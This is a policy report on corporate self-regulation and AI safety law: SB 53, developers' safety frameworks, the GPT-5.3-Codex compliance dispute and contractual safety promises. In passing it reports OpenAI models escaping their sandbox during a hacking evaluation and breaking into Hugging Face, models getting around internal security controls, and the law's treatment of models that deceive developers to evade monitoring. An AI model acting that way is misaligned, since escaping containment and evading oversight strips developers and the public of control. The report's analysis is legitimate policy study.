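A company can therefore copy the visible parts of a good programme, get the reduced penalty and carry on as before. Suppose a violation would earn a company $6 million but carry a 20% chance of a $40 million fine. The expected penalty is $8 million, so the company does better by obeying the law. Now suppose a cosmetic programme costs $500,000 and leads judges to halve the fine. The expected penalty falls to $4 million, so breaking the law costs the company $4.5 million on average, including the programme, which is less than the $6 million it would earn.

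Honest companies also lose money on compliance programmes. They may already obey the law because their managers care about it and reward staff who obey it, but they still have to buy the manuals and training that courts expect, in case an employee breaks the law. Lawyers and compliance consultants gain from selling these programmes, and Krawiec thought they exaggerated court decisions to make the programmes seem indispensable.

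The evidence Krawiec collected gives little support to the idea that such programmes prevent misconduct. One researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies about their ethics codes and concluded that the codes changed behaviour only on "very rare occasions". Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of programme the sentencing guidelines recommend, and none found that it deterred violations. In the most recent study, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law.

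That last result may have arisen because a company that has been in trouble has more reason to set up a compliance programme. None of the three studies assigned programmes at random, so they can't rule this out. The studies are stronger evidence that outsiders can learn little from a programme's existence than that programmes never work. Krawiec did not claim that they never work, and thought most managers were sincere.

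### Responsible Care: an industry code without penalties

The chemical industry's experience is a larger test of what a programme achieves when nobody punishes companies for neglecting it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry, and the share with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

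For example, the codes required members to have a programme for reducing waste, but each company decided how much to reduce. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

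King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used emissions reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit:

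relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A facility with a positive score was dirtier than expected for its size and branch of industry. Members tended to have higher scores than non-members. King and Lenox expected this, because dirty companies had the most to gain from membership. After an accident, a member could point to Responsible Care as evidence that it had not been negligent. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

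In King and Lenox's main analysis, members of Responsible Care reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that estimate of the effect of membership relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other companies, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

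The programme's effect on the industry as a whole is less clear. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the industry improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have improved non-members' performance more than members', by drawing outsiders' attention to non-members. If so, comparing the two groups would understate the programme's effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

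The American nuclear industry had a code that worked better, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox cite. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could turn to the government's nuclear regulator when a company would not improve. The institute twice passed its assessment of a company to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of punishment may not explain all of the code's success. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, as well as clear and impartial checks on whether members comply.

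### Which companies keep a promise to police themselves

Some companies keep their promises to police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones kept their commitments to police themselves.

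Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were much less likely to follow through.

The seemingly contradictory results for surveillance and threats concern different moments. Surveillance continues after a company has made its promise, so somebody is more likely to notice if the company does nothing. A threat made beforehand may produce a promise from a company that mainly wants the regulator to go away. This might happen because threats make managers less willing to cooperate, or simply because they bring in companies that never intended to change. In the first case, regulators should make fewer threats, and in the second, they should watch the reluctant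 companies more closely.

Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that, in a companion study by the same researchers, facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators then scrutinised them less. The researchers found both effects at facilities with clean records, but no evidence of either at facilities with worse records. Regulators were apparently relaxing their scrutiny at the right facilities. An AI regulator would be making a mistake if it reduced scrutiny of every developer with a good safety framework, because those would include developers that had broken their earlier promises.

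Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of companies' willingness to do the right thing but can't replace enforcement. The companies they studied were not a random sample, and those that volunteered may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not record.

### Laws that require companies to write their own plans

A legislator can also make self-regulation compulsory. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three ways to regulate a meat-processing plant. The government could order the plant to use particular equipment, limit the bacteria in the finished meat, or require the plant to work out for itself where contamination might occur and how to prevent it. They call the third management-based regulation.

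American meat and poultry plants have had to make such plans since the government issued new rules in 1996. A plant lists the hazards at each stage of processing, identifies the points where it can control them, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature for cooking. It decides how often to measure the temperature, what to do if it is too low, and how to keep the affected meat off the market, and it must keep records. Government inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read it, check the records, and take their own samples. A plant breaks the law if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

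This approach suits industries where companies differ widely and the government finds it hard to measure harm. Companies know their own processes best and may find cheaper or better precautions than an official would. Their staff may also follow rules more willingly if they helped write them. AI developers' safety frameworks are similar plans, with capability thresholds in place of critical temperatures. A meat inspector can test a sample for bacteria, but an AI regulator has no comparable way to test whether a developer's plan has worked.

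The best evidence on whether compulsory planning changes conduct comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, compared the 14 American states that adopted planning rules for these chemicals in the 1990s with states that did not. Some of the rules were very mild. Massachusetts, for instance, required plants to write a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry it out.

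Bennear compared changes at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants covered by the rules cut their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The improvement appears to have faded after several years. Plants may have made the cheap changes first and found little else worth doing, or planning may have become a routine exercise.

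The study avoids one weakness of the research on Responsible Care, because plants did not choose whether the rules applied to them. But states that adopted the rules may also have taken other steps to reduce pollution, and the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes, and also found strong evidence that such measures can affect releases. Even so, Coglianese and Nash wrote in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the benefits were too small and unreliable for society to depend mainly on this approach.

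### Companies that do more than the law requires

Many companies take precautions that no regulator has demanded. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for *Shades of Green* (2003). Many polluted less than their permits allowed. Differences between the countries' rules explained little of the variation between mills, while pressure from local communities and environmental groups, and managers' attitudes, explained more.

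The researchers called this community pressure a "social licence" to operate. A mill can't easily move, and neighbours who dislike the smell can complain to politicians or fight its next application to expand. Some managers did the minimum and resented it, while others looked for environmental improvements because they believed in them or thought they would help the business. Regulation had forced the whole industry to install expensive equipment over the previous decades, but it explained less about why one mill was cleaner than another at a given time.

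Fourteen mills are too few to establish how common this is, and the pressure depends on people noticing the pollution. The same three researchers also wrote an EPA workshop paper on the limits of social licence and the continuing importance of economic factors. AI developers' neighbours may object to the noise of a data centre, but they can't tell whether model weights are badly guarded, so managers' attitudes probably matter more in AI. Those attitudes can also change when a company gets a new chief executive or a stronger competitor.

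Penalties sometimes weaken willingness to cooperate. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000), six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres removed the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting apparently came to see the extra time as something they could buy.

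"A Fine Is a Price" found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness. The finding is weak evidence against large penalties for AI developers, because the fine was small and a much larger one would presumably have made parents hurry. A rich developer is more likely to treat a smaller penalty as a fee, such as one under SB 53, where the maximum is $1 million. Public condemnation of a violation could reduce that risk by making clear that the fine is a punishment.

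People in the same company may also react differently to the same regulator. A study of safety practices, co-authored by the sociologist Susan Silbey, found that staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their contact with it was. At an AI developer, a security engineer who has spent years asking for better protection of model weights may welcome an inspector's criticism, while a product manager with a release deadline may see it only as a delay.

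### How to recognise a working programme

Outsiders can look for signs that are harder to fake than a policy document. The US Department of Justice's guidance for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), contains questions about whether a compliance programme has enough resources and power and whether it works in practice. Budget, the authority to stop work, access to information, and discipline are especially useful for judging an AI developer.

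Prosecutors ask whether a company has refused its compliance staff's requests for resources, and why. This is more revealing than total spending, because a company can spend a lot on useless staff training. For an AI developer, the relevant resources include computing power as well as money. A safety team of 50 people may be unable to test a model properly if product teams get priority in using the chips.

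A written power to stop work means little if people are afraid to use it. The guidance therefore includes a question about whether the company has stopped or changed any deals because of compliance concerns. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested are evidence of this kind. A committee that has never delayed anything might be weak, or it might oversee a careful company, so an investigator would also want to know whether it had ever objected and been overruled.

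Safety staff also need to get information without relying on the people they are checking. If they can read test results and monitoring logs directly, a product team can't hide a bad result by leaving it out of a summary. It helps if the head of safety can speak to the board without the chief executive present. An investigator can check how well this works by choosing a recent incident and finding out when the head of safety, the chief executive and the board each learned about it.

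Discipline is probably the hardest sign to fake, because it requires the company to give up something it values. A company that punishes a junior engineer for skipping a test, but promotes the executive who set the impossible deadline, teaches its staff that the deadline matters more than the test. Investigators can compare how the company treated people of different ranks for similar breaches, and check whether any manager lost a bonus. A record with no breaches at all is suspicious in a large company, since nobody may have been looking for them or staff may have been afraid to report them.

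## Laws that hold developers to their own written policies

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write safety plans and follow them, but it sets no standard for how much they must promise. The state can now punish a developer for breaking its own rules, so the developer has a new reason to write rules that are easy to keep. Meat plants in the United States also write their own safety plans, but a plant breaks the law if its plan is inadequate.

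### Whom the law covers

SB 53 sorts companies by the amount of computation they use in training and by revenue. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take a little under four months to do that many. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

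Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But it faces no fine under SB 53 if it ignores these duties, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

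### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company. A developer could arguably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it consults them whenever it sees fit. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that companies must explain what they are doing but need not prove that it works.

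The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must then describe what kind of information it has removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

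A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it tells the office about. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests.

### Which incidents developers must report

A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and imminent danger to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027.

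These deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. A developer could therefore have the weights of its most dangerous model stolen and have no duty to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody was hurt.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, because it injured nobody and happened during a safety evaluation. That is probably right, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations applies only to those designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models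 could hack. The state could perhaps have argued that the escape was reportable, but it would have had to show that exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving OpenAI and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident anyway.

### Whistleblowers, false statements and fines

The state has no routine way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

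The law protects employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter.

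SB 53 bars AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans have an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception does not cover failing to follow the framework itself.

The fine for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was nearing $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the maximum fine for a violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. If the attorney general declines to bring a case,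 a competitor or an injured member of the public can't bring it instead.

### The reason to promise less

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise to run a particular test before every release. The promise would reassure customers, which would be worth $1 million to the developer. There is a 20% chance that the test will one day delay an important model, costing the developer $20 million. If the developer then breaks its promise, it expects to lose $3 million in fines, legal fees and bad publicity.

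The developer would break the promise, because $3 million is less than $20 million. Making the promise therefore costs it an average of $600,000, which is 20% of $3 million. This is less than the $1 million benefit, so it makes the promise.

If the legislature raises the fine so that the developer expects to lose $10 million by breaking its promise, the promise costs $2 million on average, and the developer leaves it out. If the expected loss rises to $50 million, the developer would keep any promise it had made, at a cost of $20 million when the delay comes. The promise would then cost $4 million on average, so the developer still will not make it. In this example, higher fines make the company safer only if the law also requires the test.

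Real developers have some reasons to resist this temptation. The attorney general could sue over a framework that barely addressed the ten required matters. Employees may object to a weak document, and journalists can compare it with a rival's. A developer that already has a detailed policy also attracts attention if it removes the detail, though it can avoid some of that by keeping the old policy and writing a different one for the regulator.

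### Anthropic's two policies

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It could have named its Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework under the law, but it published a new Frontier Compliance Framework instead and kept the older policy as a voluntary one.

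AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a policy whose thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that could do AI research by themselves. The legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, also covers cyberattacks and sabotage by the AI itself.

The two policies differ most in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. At the time, the voluntary policy required specific stronger safeguards, and a pause if they were not ready. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework sorts models into risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to the tiers. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

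Anthropic's more favourable explanation is that the compliance framework meets the law's requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. If companies could be fined for missing any goal they published, they might stop publishing goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay from inside Anthropic, also argues that voluntary practices can be useful without being ironclad, because regulators find it easier to require what companies already do. Its author had hoped that such practices would become a minimum for regulation if governments grew more willing to act. SB 53 has only partly fulfilled that hope, because it lets each company write its own minimum.

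Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It could have done so without a separate document, because SB 53 would have let it make the same change to an enforceable policy if it published its reasons within 30 days, and it published its reasons anyway. If Anthropic had named the older policy as the legal one, the promise would have been enforceable for less than eight weeks, from 1 January to 24 February.

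The arrangement has a more lasting effect on the promises Anthropic still makes. Anthropic has promised to keep its existing protections against biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and to publish regular Risk Reports. If those promises are only in its voluntary policy, the attorney general can't easily fine the company for breaking them while they are still in the text.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

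The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, made the first public accusation of a violation less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. It said OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as its first with High capability in cybersecurity.

The framework requires safeguards for such a model against misalignment, which here means the model causing severe harm of its own accord rather than at a user's request. The safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. In her article for the group, Gallagher notes that OpenAI said near the beginning of its safety report that it was activating the relevant safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

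OpenAI answered that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers these safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

The disputed words are in a table that describes the risks of a model with High hacking ability in one column and lists the safeguards OpenAI requires in another. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in the risks column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to bypass its controls could undermine its defences against every other danger. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without any condition about autonomy, so on the wording alone, the critics have the better case.

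OpenAI has a better argument based on the clause's purpose. If the safeguard is meant to counter a danger that requires autonomy, it is of little use for a model that lacks autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments it could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. OpenAI might therefore have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long, which is different from claiming that the requirement did not apply.

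But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, examined the clause before there was a model to argue about. It concluded that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This supports the Midas Project's reading, although "probably" also gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that the text was unclear.

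A court would have to decide what the clause means and how widely OpenAI was using the model internally, which outsiders did not know. If OpenAI had sincerely misread its own policy, that might excuse a misleading statement about compliance but would not excuse failing to comply. The attorney general or a judge might still treat the violation as less serious.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often have good reasons not to comment, but other developers learned little about how likely the state was to act on a similar complaint. The same safeguards came up again in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented them for the large-scale internal use of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI also rated High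 in cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as the company's framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remained in force as company policy. The two documents differ as follows:

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of harm** | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
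| **Main risks** | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| **At the middle level of hacking ability** | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" safeguards, tailored to the model |
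| **At the highest level** | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | No specific response |
| **Outside evaluators** | OpenAI will use them if it decides that a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" use them |
| **If a rival drops its safeguards** | OpenAI may lower its own, on certain conditions | No such clause |

OpenAI copied its definitions of the most dangerous hacking and biological capabilities almost word for word from the older document, but left out what it had promised to do when a model reached them. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June, the framework it had named under SB 53 would not have contained the clause that the Midas Project accused it of breaking. That framework also lacked the promise to stop development, which became important in August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have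 reached the Critical level.

The newer document is stronger in some respects. It applies to smaller disasters and to more kinds of risk, and it has no escape clause for competition. It also commits OpenAI to withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment", and it describes its tiers for manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The attorney general would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI had accepted too much risk than that it had skipped a safeguard named in the document.

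OpenAI had a legitimate need for a new document because European rules treat manipulation as a main risk, for example, and the Preparedness Framework does not. The company presents the older policy as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how it meets its legal duties. This would explain why the newer document covers more risks, but not why it omits the specific safeguards, which OpenAI could have included without breaking any law. The most likely reason, as in the earlier example, is that a promise is riskier for a company to make when it can be enforced. Lawyers writing for regulators would tend to avoid firm promises even if the company fully intended to carry on as before.

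SB 53 may still apply, at least in part, to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and this older policy fits that description too. OpenAI also writes that the old and new documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers of the new one to an appendix of the old one for details of how it decides on releases. The attorney general could argue that a company can't escape its duties by choosing a different label for a policy. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a company writes in a voluntary policy about managing catastrophic risk. However, a promise that a company made sincerely and later broke was not necessarily false when the company made it.

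### Laws that set minimum content

The European Union demands more of companies that sign the safety chapter of its voluntary *Code of Practice* (final version, 10 July 2025). They must assess four named risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must set risk tiers, explain why they consider them appropriate, and describe in general terms which safeguards they would need at each tier. They also must not release a model whose risks they can't justify as acceptable.

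The Code requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test the most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. It also defines reportable incidents more broadly. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit that description, though the AI Act's research exemptions may complicate this.

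A developer that signs the Code must give the AI Office its full framework but can publish just a summary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is such a summary for European purposes, so the confidential version may contain the safeguards for each risk tier that the public one lacks. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that matches safeguards to risk tiers. If OpenAI's full framework does the same, European officials could hold the company to commitments that aren't available to people in California.

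New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that developers do not write themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with requirements modelled on California's. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state is creating an office to oversee developers.

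Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, its 2026 legislation on outside audits. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, listed it among "recent and pending state laws". An audit fills one of the gaps in SB 53 because someone other than the developer checks whether the developer followed its own policies. But Gallagher argues that an audit is of little use if the standard is weak. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a framework that required almost nothing.

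Writing the missing standard is hard. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to work out the best standards, and who thinks technologists should lead. She agrees that legislators should not write technical rules, but does not accept that companies should write their own. American companies follow accounting standards written by an independent board of experts, which a federal agency oversees. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the results it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. That would stop developers from weakening their own standards, but bodies competing for developers' business might try to please them, as Gujarat's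 auditors pleased the factories.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with European rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that reflected what companies already did had become law. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that he recommended the new law to other states as a blueprint.

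### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted better cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around internal security controls. The Hugging Face break-in had exposed this weakness a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, it wrote a letter urging California to let developers comply through the European Code and their agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models (OpenAI, 2025). But a year later it was asking for additional duties.

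OpenAI had a commercial reason to want such laws. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's statement that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and considers how such requirements would affect competitors. OpenAI had already paid for its safeguards, so it would gain if its rivals had to do the same. But a company that sincerely wanted to keep expensive safeguards would ask for the same law, because it could then keep them without falling behind. The details of a proposal can help distinguish the two motives. A rule that applied to every developer would be more useful as a barrier to competition than one that applied only to developers with models as capable as Astra, which would protect the public without burdening small companies.

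### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could pass a law that overrides these state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

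In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. According to Gallagher, its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards. If Congress had followed them, a developer that broke its own framework would have faced no penalty under California law or a federal equivalent. By early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also written a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

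OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) recommends strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and creating a national framework that builds on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this approach "reverse federalism" because Congress would turn the states' rules into national ones. This would protect people in every state and give developers one set of rules. But if Congress copied SB 53 without setting minimum requirements for developers' policies, developers would still have an incentive to promise less, and states could lose the power to correct it.

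Anthropic wants Congress to pre-empt state laws only if it passes a rigorous federal regime that at least matches the strongest measures in the company's proposal. Even then, Anthropic would limit pre-emption to specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risks and licensing evaluators. People would keep their existing right to sue under state statutes and common law, so a developer that followed every federal rule could still face a negligence claim.

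## Safety promises made in contracts

A developer can rewrite its policy at any time but needs the other side's agreement to change a contract. A contract can therefore hold a developer to a safety promise that no law requires, if someone wants the promise, has enough bargaining power to get it, and can enforce it.

### What makes a promise enforceable

Suppose a hospital pays a developer for an AI system that summarises patients' records, and the contract obliges the developer to tell the hospital within 24 hours if anyone breaks into the system. The term is definite because a judge can tell whether 24 hours have passed. The hospital can sue because it is a party to the contract and paid for the promise. It can discover an unreported break-in if the contract lets it inspect the security logs. A court can award the hospital damages or order the developer to comply.

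The public usually cannot enforce a published safety policy under contract law. The policy is loosely worded and hard to check from outside, and it is not a contract with the public because the public pays nothing for it. A reader who discovered a breach would also struggle to show any loss that a court could compensate.

A large customer can write a developer's safety policy into its own contract. A regulator can also treat a false safety claim as deception, though it would then be enforcing the law against deception and using the policy only as evidence. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year after its restructuring.

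Signing a promise does not make it legally enforceable. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that, in the White House accord on independent auditors, six technology executives also promised that their companies' tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord is voluntary, so a company hacked by one of their models could not sue under it.

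Even a real contract does little for people who aren't party to it. If the hospital's AI system damages the computers of a clinic across the road, the clinic can't sue on a contract it never signed. Courts make an exception when the parties clearly meant to benefit a particular outsider, as when a father names his daughter as the beneficiary of his life insurance. The parties to a commercial AI contract are unlikely to intend to benefit everyone a model might harm, so the clinic would need another kind of claim, such as negligence.

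### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California comes much closer to passing the test. OpenAI began as a charity and later added a commercial arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a special class of shares that lets it appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change because they supervise charities. They agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's version of them.

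Under the most ambitious term, the company's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. If the directors are deciding whether to delay a model with weak safeguards, for example, they must ignore the sales they would lose.

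However, the memorandum does not define what counts as a safety issue. Directors might have to decide whether a paid product or a safety team gets 10,000 chips, which is both a safety and a business decision. Such choices may become more common. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports on a December 2026 memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would be the company's most important business metric. He also told them to resist commercial pressures that got in the way of the mission.

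Even when a decision is plainly about safety, it is hard to prove what the directors considered. A director who wants the revenue from an early release can argue that humanity will benefit from having the model sooner. The attorney general would need minutes, emails or testimony to show that this was not the real reason.

The mission is also very general, and OpenAI has often reworded its description of it. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. The memorandum prevents some further changes by defining the mission as the one stated in the charity's certificate of incorporation at the time of the restructuring.

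The power of the board's safety committee is easier to enforce. The committee belongs to the charity, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the company released a model after the committee refused permission, the breach would be obvious.

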